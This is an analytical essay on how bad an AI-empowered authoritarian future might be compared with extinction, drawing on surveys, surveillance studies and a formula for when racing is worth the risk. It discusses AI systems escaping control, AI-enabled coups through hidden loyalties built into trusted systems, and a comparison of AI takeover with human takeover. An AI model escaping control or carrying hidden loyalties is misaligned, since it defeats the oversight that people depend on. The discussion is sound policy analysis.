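Optimists can accept all this and still expect people to live well. China produces roughly $20 trillion of output a year. Paying each of its 1.4 billion people $50,000 a year would cost $70 trillion, three and a half times as much. If AI made the economy a hundred times larger, the same payments would take 3.5 per cent of output.

If making everyone comfortable took only a small share of a state's wealth, a ruler would need only slight goodwill to do it. No past ruler has been in this position, because even the most powerful had to save resources to defend against rivals. China's campaign against rural poverty suggests that its leaders have some goodwill, since scattered poor villagers posed little threat to them. AI could also help a government avoid economic disasters like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise China rapidly, which led to the famine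 of 1959–61.

That last point assumes that the ruler wants to hear the truth. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward in 1959, Mao dismissed him and continued the campaign. An AI adviser could give more accurate warnings than Peng did, but a ruler could ignore it or have engineers build a more agreeable one.

The argument that a ruler would be generous because it takes little sacrifice also assumes that the ruler has modest ambitions. A ruler who wants palaces and statues will have plenty left over for other people, but one who wants to turn every available resource into weapons, spacecraft or monuments to an ideology will see even 3.5 per cent as a sacrifice. A ruler who hated some group would also have to give up much less to persecute them.

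Optimists also expect less repression from a ruler whom nobody can overthrow. Today a government may jail a poet because a poem could start a protest that grows into a revolution. If small drones could disable anyone who attempted violence, the poem would not threaten the government. The government could forbid rebellion and leave people free to say what they liked.

History gives little support to the idea that rulers become more generous as they become more secure. *Political Life Cycles*, by Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, finds that leaders provide fewer public goods and freedoms the longer they stay in power, and that private rewards, such as opportunities for corruption, make up a growing share of what they do provide. The study's theory also predicts that a leader's risk of losing power falls over time. If so, rulers become less generous as they become safer. The pattern applies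 to democratic leaders too. None of the leaders studied was completely secure, and one who was might behave differently.

The largest relaxations of authoritarian rule have mostly followed a change of leader. The Soviet Union became much less murderous after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged twice, let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives. North Korea's ruling family has been in power since 1948 and has allowed nothing comparable.

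Even if a secure ruler did relax, people might not value the result much. A woman in Wuhan could call the leader a fool in the public square without risking arrest, but it wouldn't change anything. She would be better off than someone imprisoned for saying it, and to a hedonist that may be most of what matters. But someone who values free speech because it lets people correct their government would see little improvement.

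### AI and repression so far

Researchers have measured the effects of AI on political control most closely in China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with local government purchasing records. When unrest in a prefecture, a large administrative district, rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial-recognition software rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter, and purchases of high-resolution cameras by about 0.4.

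Places with growing discontent might have been buying more software anyway. Beraja and colleagues therefore also looked at unrest they could predict from weather changes and from protests elsewhere in China at the time. The effect on software purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38.

They also used the weather to test whether the software reduced unrest. Weather that usually accompanies unrest had about a quarter less effect on it where police had one standard deviation more facial-recognition software, and about half as much effect where they also had more cameras. AI that other local departments had bought made no clear difference, and neither did cameras without the software.

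The estimate for the software alone is fairly imprecise, and Beraja and colleagues don't think AI is the main reason for China's political stability. The data can't show whether potential protesters stayed at home because they were afraid or because the police had detained the organisers. But the results are good evidence that even the AI of the 2010s helped local governments suppress unrest.

Police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought the software, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. A government that needs fewer officers on the street has less to fear from officers who sympathise with protesters. The purchases also helped the industry grow. Companies that won a police contract in a place with recent unrest produced about 49 per cent more software within two years, including products for ordinary businesses. They also became three times as likely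 to start exporting.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how AI sharply reduces the money and labour that a state needs to watch its population. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people full-time and had nearly twice as many informers. With a language model, a state can read everyone's messages without a large staff, and can pick out a joke about the leader that a search for banned words would miss.

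Surveillance may have less effect on people once they are used to it. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan studied two Chinese surveillance pilots using national surveys that happened to coincide with them. People followed the rules much more closely soon after the systems appeared. The effect later faded as people got used to being watched and learned what they could get away with, and strengthening the surveillance did not restore it. The finding concerns everyday obedience, however, and a government that can stop a revolt may not care about minor offenses such as jaywalking.

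*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because it will leave them with many redundant and discontented citizens and because the AI systems themselves may escape control. The first danger depends on whether those citizens can organise, which surveillance makes harder. The second is more serious, but losing control of a very powerful AI could cause human extinction, so it gives little reason to expect better lives for citizens.

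In *Alignment to Evil*, Tetraspace suggests that authoritarian rulers may be especially bad at making AI do what they want, because they punish people who bring bad news. Stalin favoured the crank biologist Trofim Lysenko over real geneticists, which harmed Soviet farming. But he also employed excellent nuclear physicists, who built him an atomic bomb. A ruler who understood that a badly controlled AI could kill them too would have a strong reason to listen to the experts.

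### The worst regimes and how they ended

A ruler's dependence on workers and soldiers doesn't reliably protect people. Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot all needed workers and soldiers, and they still killed millions of people. Stalin's officials seized grain from starving peasants in 1932–33 while the state continued to export it. A few years later, Stalin had many of the army's senior commanders shot, not long before Germany invaded. Pol Pot's Khmer Rouge emptied Cambodia's cities, forced the inhabitants to work in the fields and killed many of the educated people the country needed.

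This history shows that a ruler's beliefs and character can matter more than economic interest, which weakens the claim that rulers treat people well only because they need them. Automation might therefore change less than pessimists fear under a fairly benevolent ruler, but it would remove what little restraint there was on a murderous one.

Althaus and colleagues, in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, blame fanatical ideologies for much of the killing in eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. By fanaticism they mean absolute certainty, hatred of an enemy group and a willingness to use any means. They count only intentional killing, which excludes disasters such as the famines in British India. China's present leaders are far more pragmatic than Mao was, so their rule gives no reason to expect slaughter on that scale soon. It is harder to predict who might lead the country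 later, and what would happen if nobody could remove them.

| Regime | Years | What ended the worst period |
|---|---|---|
| Stalin's Soviet Union | Late 1920s–1953 | Stalin's death |
| Nazi Germany | 1933–1945 | Defeat in war |
| Mao's China | 1949–1976 | Mao's death |
| Khmer Rouge Cambodia | 1975–1979 | Invasion by Vietnam |
| North Korea | 1948 to the present | Nothing so far |

No popular uprising brought down any of these regimes at its worst. 80,000 Hours explains how AI could remove the three usual ways tyrannies end: foreign intervention, revolt and succession. A state with much better AI than its rivals could defeat or intimidate them. Surveillance and autonomous weapons could prevent revolts. Succession is the hardest problem for a dictator to solve, but AI might speed up research on extending life. A ruler could also leave an AI in charge of the army and police, with instructions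 to pursue the same goals forever and copies that check one another for errors.

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), also considers succession the weak point of totalitarian states. They have to expose their future leaders to the outside world to keep up with freer rivals, and some of those leaders lose faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals. Caplan therefore thinks the greatest dangers are technologies that solve the succession problem and political moves towards world government.

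Lock-in would make the first ruler's character extremely important. Suppose each new leader has a 2 per cent chance of being another Stalin. Over 50 leaders, the chance of at least one is about 64 per cent, but any such leader eventually dies. If the first leader to control advanced AI never has to be replaced, the chance is only 2 per cent, but another Stalin would rule permanently. The true chance may well be higher, since ruthless people are probably better than most at winning power in a dictatorship.

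80,000 Hours puts the chance of permanent totalitarianism over roughly the next century at below 1 per cent. Caplan has estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Both figures are guesses, and neither is a direct answer to the question about China. They include the chance that no authoritarian state ever gains enough power. The argument from life satisfaction is about a future in which one does, and the risk in that future must be higher.

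A tyranny also doesn't have to rule the world to last. Althaus and colleagues cite forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus who gave a 74 per cent chance that several powers would share control of transformative AI. Some of these powers could be brutal regimes that nobody dares to invade, like North Korea today. Their people could remain trapped even if most of humanity were free.

### A survey on endless punishment

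Most tyrants have used cruelty mainly to stay in power, but some seem to have wanted their victims to suffer. The Khmer Rouge tortured and killed more than 12,000 people at Tuol Sleng prison in Phnom Penh, and the torture often went beyond what was needed to obtain information or spread fear. A ruler who believed that enemies deserved to suffer could use advanced technology to keep them alive and in pain for much longer than any past torturer could.

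Althaus and colleagues surveyed people in six countries to find out how common such beliefs are. They counted a respondent as endorsing endless punishment only if the person agreed with a statement in favour of it, said that the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and thought that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved this. The table gives the range of results for each group of countries.

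| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If hell doesn't exist, we should create it | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system of endless pain for those who deserve it | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Depending on the statement, about 16 to 19 per cent of Chinese respondents and 10 to 14 per cent of Americans met all three conditions. Most people in China are not religious, so belief in a literal hell can't be the whole explanation.

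But the data are poor. Althaus and colleagues questioned 3,082 people but kept only 1,084, because the others had failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly or given impossible or contradictory answers. Before this filtering, a quarter of the Chinese respondents said that at least 58 per cent of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. Afterwards, a quarter said at least 10 per cent did. Critics took this drop as a sign that many Chinese respondents had answered carelessly, and suspected that some careless answers remained.

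The researchers replied that random answers would rarely meet all three conditions, and that the main results hardly changed when they put the excluded people back in. They are right about random answers, which would have about a 4 per cent chance of qualifying. But someone who rushed through by always choosing the last option would qualify, because "forever" was the last of 11 choices and the slider for the share of humanity ended at 100 per cent.

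The difference between the two countries may also be due to chance. If the 1,084 people were spread evenly, there were only about 180 in each country, too few to distinguish reliably between 17 and 12 per cent. The online samples did not represent whole populations, and the questions may have meant slightly different things in translation. Respondents also faced no consequences for saying that evil people should suffer forever, and few of those who said so would probably act to make it happen.

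The results are still a reason to worry about anyone having unlimited power. If one American in eight supports endless punishment, the other seven can outvote them. Under a dictator with advanced AI, only the dictator's opinion would count. The difference in political systems therefore matters much more than the few percentage points between Chinese and American opinion.

### Who would live in such a future?

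Gallup's Chinese respondents are adults and teenagers alive today, most of them Han, but the population of a future lasting thousands of years could be very different. Most people in a Chinese-led world might be culturally Han, because the state had forced minorities to assimilate or had sent few of them to settle other planets. Persecution of Uyghurs and Tibetans would then affect a much smaller share of people than it does now, although forced assimilation is itself a harm. A regime that needs enemies could also find new ones within the majority, as Mao did when he attacked landlords and intellectuals.

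If computer programs can have experiences, an authoritarian state could create enormous numbers of digital minds to do its work, either copies of human brains or AI systems unlike any person. Nobody knows whether AI systems can feel anything, but if they can, they could soon outnumber the state's human inhabitants, because copying a program is much quicker than raising a child.

The welfare of digital minds could easily outweigh that of humans. Suppose 10 billion humans live at 4 points above neutral, roughly where the average Chinese life is if the neutral point is 2. They would add 40 billion points a year. If a trillion digital minds live just a tenth of a point below neutral, they would subtract 100 billion. Total welfare would then be negative 60 billion points a year, even though every human was doing well.

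A government would depend on digital workers, but this might not protect them in the way it has protected human ones. They could not emigrate, and their owner could delete any that complained and copy those that worked hardest. If contented programs worked better, the owner would have a reason to make them contented. If fear or pain worked better, the incentive would go the other way. (A program designed to love its work raises the same doubts about manufactured contentment as the citizens of *Brave New World*.)

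States already affect huge numbers of animals as well as people. China raises about half of the world's pigs, some of them in buildings more than 20 storeys high, and has long lacked a general law against cruelty to animals. The United States also has a poor record, killing more than 9 billion chickens a year, nearly all from factory farms. If either country took its present farming methods to other planets, far more animals could suffer than do today. Cheap cultivated meat might instead end factory farming under any government, because few people eat meat in order to make animals suffer.

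Wild animals could matter even more if settlers took whole ecosystems with them, since most wild animals die young from hunger, disease or predators. In a reply to readers, Althaus is less worried about this than about deliberate cruelty. People who value nature don't usually want the animals in it to suffer, so they might accept ways to prevent the suffering while leaving the landscape intact. A ruler who wanted enemies to suffer would have no reason to accept such a compromise.

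Open societies may be more likely to extend protection to animals and digital minds, because campaigners can publish evidence and pressure politicians. The European Union banned the barest cages for laying hens in 2012 after decades of campaigning. But elections won't help digital minds unless voters care about them, and voters who profit from digital minds' labour may prefer not to ask whether those minds can suffer.

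## How should an authoritarian future be weighed against extinction?

Nobody can confidently predict how an authoritarian state with advanced AI would treat people, but governments and AI companies still have to decide how fast to build advanced AI. They can work out how bad such a future would have to be to justify accepting a given risk of extinction to avoid it.

### When racing is worth the risk

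Suppose extinction has a value of 0, a future led by liberal democracies has a value of 1, and a future led by an authoritarian state has a value of *a*. The authoritarian future is nearly as good as the democratic one if *a* is 0.9, and worse than extinction if *a* is negative.

Suppose, as an invented case, that if the United States and its allies develop AI cautiously, there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction, a 40 per cent chance that an authoritarian state leads and a 50 per cent chance that democracies do. Racing would halve the chance of an authoritarian lead to 20 per cent but raise the chance of extinction to 15 per cent, leaving 65 per cent for the democracies. If extinction is worth 0, a democratic lead 1 and an authoritarian lead *a*, the expected value is 0.5 + 0.4*a* for caution and 0.65 + 0.2*a* for racing. Racing is better if *a* is below 0.75.

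The general rule follows in the same way. Racing takes some amount, Δq, off the chance of an authoritarian lead and adds some amount, Δp, to the chance of extinction. Replacing an authoritarian future with a democratic one gains 1 − *a*, and replacing a democratic future with extinction loses 1. Racing is therefore better only when

Δq(1 − *a*) > Δp

This choice depends on how much racing adds to the chance of extinction, whatever that chance was initially. The table shows the largest increase in extinction risk worth accepting if racing lowers the chance of an authoritarian lead by 20 percentage points.

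| Relative value (*a*) | What it could mean | Most extra extinction risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Average Chinese and American lives today, neutral point of 2 | 3 points |
| 0.59 | The same lives, neutral point of 5 | 8.2 points |
| 0.1 | Decent lives, but most of the possible value lost | 18 points |
| 0 | As bad as extinction | 20 points |
| −0.5 | Worse than extinction | 30 points |

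Someone who thinks *a* is 0.85 should object to most races. At that value, a race that added 5 percentage points to the risk of extinction would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of an authoritarian lead by more than 33 points. If *a* is 0.1, a cut of 6 points would be enough.

William MacAskill and Guive Assadi consider a similar case in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI could shape the long-term future. In their example, terrorists with engineered diseases have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk but make the future 5 per cent less valuable at all times, partly by locking in more authoritarian control. If a future with neither the risk nor the government is worth 1, the expected value is 0.95 with the government and 0.99 without it, so humanity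 does better to live with the risk.

MacAskill and Assadi use the example to argue against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb that people who want to do the most good should simply maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. The rule makes sense if every future is either excellent or close to worthless. But a permanent dictator could make the world anything from as bad as possible to as good as possible, depending on what the dictator wanted. So *a* has to be an average over very different regimes, weighted by how likely each one is.

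### What the formula leaves out

Racing may not reduce the chance of an authoritarian lead at all. If China speeds up whenever the United States does, both countries may reach dangerous AI sooner without changing which one leads. The reduction in that chance, Δq, would then be zero, and no extra risk of extinction would be worth accepting.

Racing may also change only the length of the American lead. One commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* points out that people rarely choose between American and Chinese artificial general intelligence (AGI), and more often choose whether China reaches it 6 to 12 months after the United States or 3 to 6 months after. Those months might matter enormously. Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, explores how ever-faster growth could let the leading country produce more than 99 per cent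 of the world's output. If an authoritarian leader would control only half of the future and democracies the other half, the extinction risk worth accepting to prevent that outcome would be half as large as if the leader controlled all of it.

Some people think an American lead would make extinction less likely. Delaney argues that far fewer people in China work on keeping very powerful AI under control. The United States is also ahead now, so any Chinese lead would probably be narrow, with both countries rushing. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill says a country with a comfortable lead could slow down at the most dangerous stage, for instance by keeping people involved in every step of AI research. If that happened, Δp could be negative, and racing would be worthwhile for any *a* below 1. But this depends on the leading country choosing to slow down after years of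 hurrying, and Delaney isn't sure the United States would.

The formula also assumes that a democracy with advanced AI would stay democratic. MacAskill thinks it might not, once its government no longer needs people to work or fight. He cites an analysis of AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who describe three dangers. A leader could have AI systems that obey them rather than the law, someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that others trust, and a small group could keep the most powerful systems for itself.

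Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the leaders of a victorious democracy seize power and produce a future no better than the authoritarian one. If 1 now stands for a future in which democracy survives, the largest extra risk worth accepting falls from 3 percentage points to 2.2 when *a* is 0.85, and from 8.2 to 6.5 when *a* is 0.59. It hardly changes when *a* is 0.1, because a 70 per cent chance of a free future is still worth much more than an authoritarian one. When *a* is −0.5 it rises from 30 points to 38, because there is less to lose from extinction if a democratic victory may end badly.

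Countries also have options besides racing or falling behind. MacAskill suggests that the United States could promise to share power and wealth with China and respect its sovereignty, in return for China letting the United States develop superintelligence alone and slowly. Inspectors could check compliance by tracking computer chips and AI researchers. He argues that 80 per cent of a very large pie is much better for a country than an 80 per cent chance of the whole pie and a 20 per cent chance of nothing. For humanity as a whole, the two may be about equally good if value rises in proportion to the share that democracies control. The deal would then be better mainly because nobody would have to race. MacAskill admits that China would be hard to persuade and that each side would be tempted to cheat, though he thinks spies would probably notice.

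Agreements to prevent extinction could themselves lead to authoritarian rule. Caplan warned on Econlib in 2008 that exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for a world government, and that uniting against threats to humanity might be more dangerous than the threats. A treaty to stop dangerous AI would need inspectors with some authority over every large data centre. A future leader could turn that authority into general control, creating the kind of regime that people race to prevent.

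### What surveys can tell us about relative value

The first two figures in the table come from life satisfaction surveys. They are estimates of *a* only if the value of a future is the average welfare of the people in it and those people resemble people alive today.

If what matters is total welfare, *a* is the product of three ratios:

*a* = (ratio of populations) × (ratio of durations) × (ratio of average welfare)

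Surveys provide evidence only about the last of these. If average welfare were 85 per cent as high under an authoritarian state as under democracies, *a* would be about 0.43 if the state settled half as many planets as democracies would have, and 1.7 if it settled twice as many. In the second case, the authoritarian future would be the better one. Nobody has much idea which case is more likely.

Even the ratio of average welfare is estimated from surveys of people with human bodies and ordinary jobs, many of whom remember being much poorer. A future population might consist mostly of digital minds, or of people whose brains the state had altered before birth. Gallup interviews with people in China today are very weak evidence about the welfare of either group.

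Someone may also value things other than welfare. Delaney takes a broadly utilitarian view but acknowledges that a CCP-led future would look considerably worse to anyone who values democracy, diversity or human rights for their own sake.

The surveys are much more useful to someone who thinks that only people alive now matter, because those are the people Gallup interviews. Extinction would take away the rest of their lives, while authoritarian rule would make those lives somewhat worse. If it made them 15 per cent worse, someone with this view should accept at most 3 percentage points of extra extinction risk in the table's example to avoid it, unless they expect advanced AI to transform the lives of people already born.

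### Decent lives and lost potential

Delaney expects people would live decent lives under the CCP but prefers an American lead, because open societies seem more likely to make further moral progress. Over the past few centuries, many societies have come to care more about peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals. Delaney thinks most of these changes began in the West and reached authoritarian states later, if at all. Taiwan shares much of the mainland's culture but is far more liberal and open to new ideas, so Delaney attributes the difference to the political system rather than "Chinese values".

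The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. Western countries also ran the Atlantic slave trade, and China's communists banned forced marriage in 1950, the year after they took power. Delaney mentions that China came last of 24 large countries for charitable giving, at 0.03 per cent of national income against 1.44 per cent in the United States, but gives this little weight because the two economies and cultures are so different. The argument is stronger on how people correct mistakes. British campaigners against slavery could publish pamphlets, organise boycotts and petition Parliament, whereas anyone who discovered a comparable wrong in a CCP-led future would need permission to talk about it.

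MacAskill believes that the quality of the future deserves much more attention than it gets. In an example from *Better Futures*, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving but would achieve only 10 per cent of the value it could. The *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* explains that removing every risk of extinction would add a 20 per cent chance of a future that is 10 per cent as good as possible, which is worth 2 per cent of the best feasible future. Making the future as good as it could be if we survive would be worth 72 per cent.

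These figures alone are not a reason to prefer a democratic lead, because a free world could also waste most of its potential. The value of *a* depends on how much better democracies would do. Suppose a near-best future is 1,000 times as good as an ordinary free one, and democracies have a 10 per cent chance of reaching it while an authoritarian state has a 2 per cent chance. Otherwise, the free future is worth 1 and the authoritarian one 0.85. The democratic lead is then worth 100.9 on average and the authoritarian lead 20.8, so *a* is 0.21, and 15.9 points of extra extinction risk would be worth accepting.

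In this example, satisfaction scores make almost no difference. If ordinary authoritarian lives were worth 0.59 instead of 0.85, *a* would still be 0.20. But if the authoritarian state's chance of reaching a near-best future were 8 per cent instead of 2, *a* would be 0.80 and only 4 points of extra risk would be worth accepting. Someone could easily pick either 2 or 8 per cent, and we have no evidence that could show which is more accurate.

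A very rich ruler could afford to pursue the best future, but MacAskill and Assadi point out that the ruler might prefer to collect planets just to own them. A dictator could also deliberately avoid moral arguments, even if there is a moral truth that would persuade anyone who heard it.

The fact that people agree today about what is good is little reassurance either. The governments in Beijing and Washington both want people to be healthy and prosperous. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that such things are useful for almost any goal, so people can agree on them and still want completely different things in the end, just as two families may both save hard, one to start a school and the other to buy a yacht.

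Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. In a free society, each of them may still spend their money on themselves because one person's contribution changes so little, even though all of them would be happier if everyone contributed. Democracies can solve this with taxes if enough voters agree. A dictator could close the farms by decree without needing their agreement, but one who didn't care about animals could keep them open forever.

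*Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues against the growing literature which holds that the best futures are hard to reach and that small errors could be permanent.

### How much better could the best future be?

The previous calculation depends heavily on the assumption that a near-best future is 1,000 times as good as an ordinary free one. If it were only 10 times as good and the chances stayed at 10 and 2 per cent, *a* would be 0.54 instead of 0.21.

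MacAskill and Assadi describe a world that most people would consider wonderful. A hundred billion people live there at any one time, all of them very happy and free to live almost as they like, and animals hardly suffer. By their own common-sense intuitions, no future could be so much better that we should give up this one for a 0.1 per cent chance of it and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. On this view there is a limit to how good things can get, and a comfortable authoritarian future might come a good part of the way to it. (It would still lack the freedom, and perhaps the kindness to animals.)

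But MacAskill and Assadi are wary of views on which value has a low upper limit. If each extra happy life adds less value when there are already many, then the value of saving people today depends on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt or live on distant planets, which seems absurd.

Badness also seems to have no limit. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. If there is a limit to how good a future can be but not to how bad, a very small chance that a sadistic ruler would fill other star systems with suffering could make *a* a large negative number. A democracy could also produce such a ruler, so someone who reasons this way may doubt that human survival is good on average under any government.

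### Regimes that never end

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord counts both extinction and "unrecoverable dystopia" as existential catastrophes. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, he has in mind cases such as a totalitarian state that gains absolute control of the world.

Ord counts such a regime as an existential catastrophe because it would close off almost all of humanity's potential. People's lives need not be worse than nothing, so a future with an *a* of 0.1 could qualify as well as one with an *a* of −0.5. Ord even includes dystopias that their inhabitants want, so a high average on the Cantril ladder would not rule out an existential catastrophe. People who say that permanent authoritarian rule would be "as bad as extinction" may therefore mean only that it would waste nearly all of humanity's potential, which is compatible with what surveys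 find in China.

A regime's effect on what happens afterwards matters more than how long the regime lasts. Suppose a totalitarian world government lasts for 1,000 years, each as bad as a free year is good, and a million free years follow. The relative value of that future, *a*, is 0.998, because the terrible period is a small part of the whole. Ord would call that period a dark age. But if there were an even chance that humanity would die out when the regime fell, *a* would be about 0.5.

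80,000 Hours expects most long-lasting totalitarian regimes to end eventually. In its more recent article, it guesses that a dictator who had the necessary technology and tried to rule forever would have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding. It expects other countries and the dictator's own people to resist.

In a chapter called "The Totalitarian Threat", Caplan wrote that "perhaps an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction". He is often cited for the view that totalitarianism could be worse than extinction, but his claim is tentative and concerns only totalitarian rule that never ends. On Econlib he wrote that if totalitarian regimes are short-lived by nature, they probably don't belong on a list of global catastrophic risks.

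Someone who shares this fear can include it in the average without assuming it will come true. If an authoritarian lead had a 5 per cent chance of producing a permanent regime with a value of −2, and would otherwise be worth 0.85, *a* would be about 0.71. The most extra extinction risk worth accepting would rise from 3 points to 5.9. If the permanent regime had a value of −20, it would rise to 23.9 points. For people who take this possibility seriously, how bad the worst regime could be therefore matters more than anything in Gallup's data.

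### Would an American lead be any better?

Other people would accept little or no extra risk to keep China from leading, because they doubt that an American-led future would be much better. An American superintelligence would be controlled by whoever was in office when it arrived, not directly by "democracy." That person would already have shown an unusual appetite for power.

Commenters on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* who defend the American side concede many criticisms of the country's present leaders but argue that voters can replace them. They also doubt that China would be as generous as its admirers expect, because Xi has spoken against "welfarism" and thinks hardship builds character. A government that censors the news could also hide a serious AI accident from people elsewhere who needed to learn from it.

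A Chinese lead might also make extinction less likely. The CCP is determined to prevent any challenge to its power, so it may see an AI it can't control as an enemy and shut it down sooner than an American company would. In 2026 the Chinese government publicised court rulings that protected workers from being replaced by AI, which suggests that it will sometimes slow the technology down to serve other goals. But officials who fear punishment may not report a misbehaving AI. If a Chinese lead did make extinction less likely, racing to prevent that lead would be harder to justify than the table suggests.

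Davidson, who studies these questions at Forethought, told Gultasli in the interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* that it is "extremely important" for democratic countries to develop advanced AI before authoritarian ones. He also thinks the competition is itself a major danger. He would not necessarily pause AI now, but he wants an agreement with China ready before a pause becomes urgent, because negotiating one during a crisis would take too long.

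Davidson also questions whether the worst outcome of a race should count as zero. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, he leans towards thinking that a person seizing control of the world would be worse than an AI doing so. People who seize power are more likely than most to be callous or vengeful, and some are sadistic. Developers, by contrast, train AI systems to be helpful and honest, and some of those traits might survive even in a system that turned against them. He admits that his optimism relies on extrapolating from current systems, and that future ones may learn mostly from tasks that reward success rather than kindness.

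If an AI that replaced humanity created something worth 0.2 on the scale, the formula would overstate the harm of racing, and every threshold in the table would rise by a quarter. With an *a* of 0.1, for example, it would be worth accepting 22.5 points of extra risk instead of 18. But if the AI created suffering, the thresholds would fall. Davidson's worry about the kind of person who seizes power applies as much in Washington as in Beijing, so it is a better argument for preventing anyone from seizing power than for making sure that the United States wins the race.
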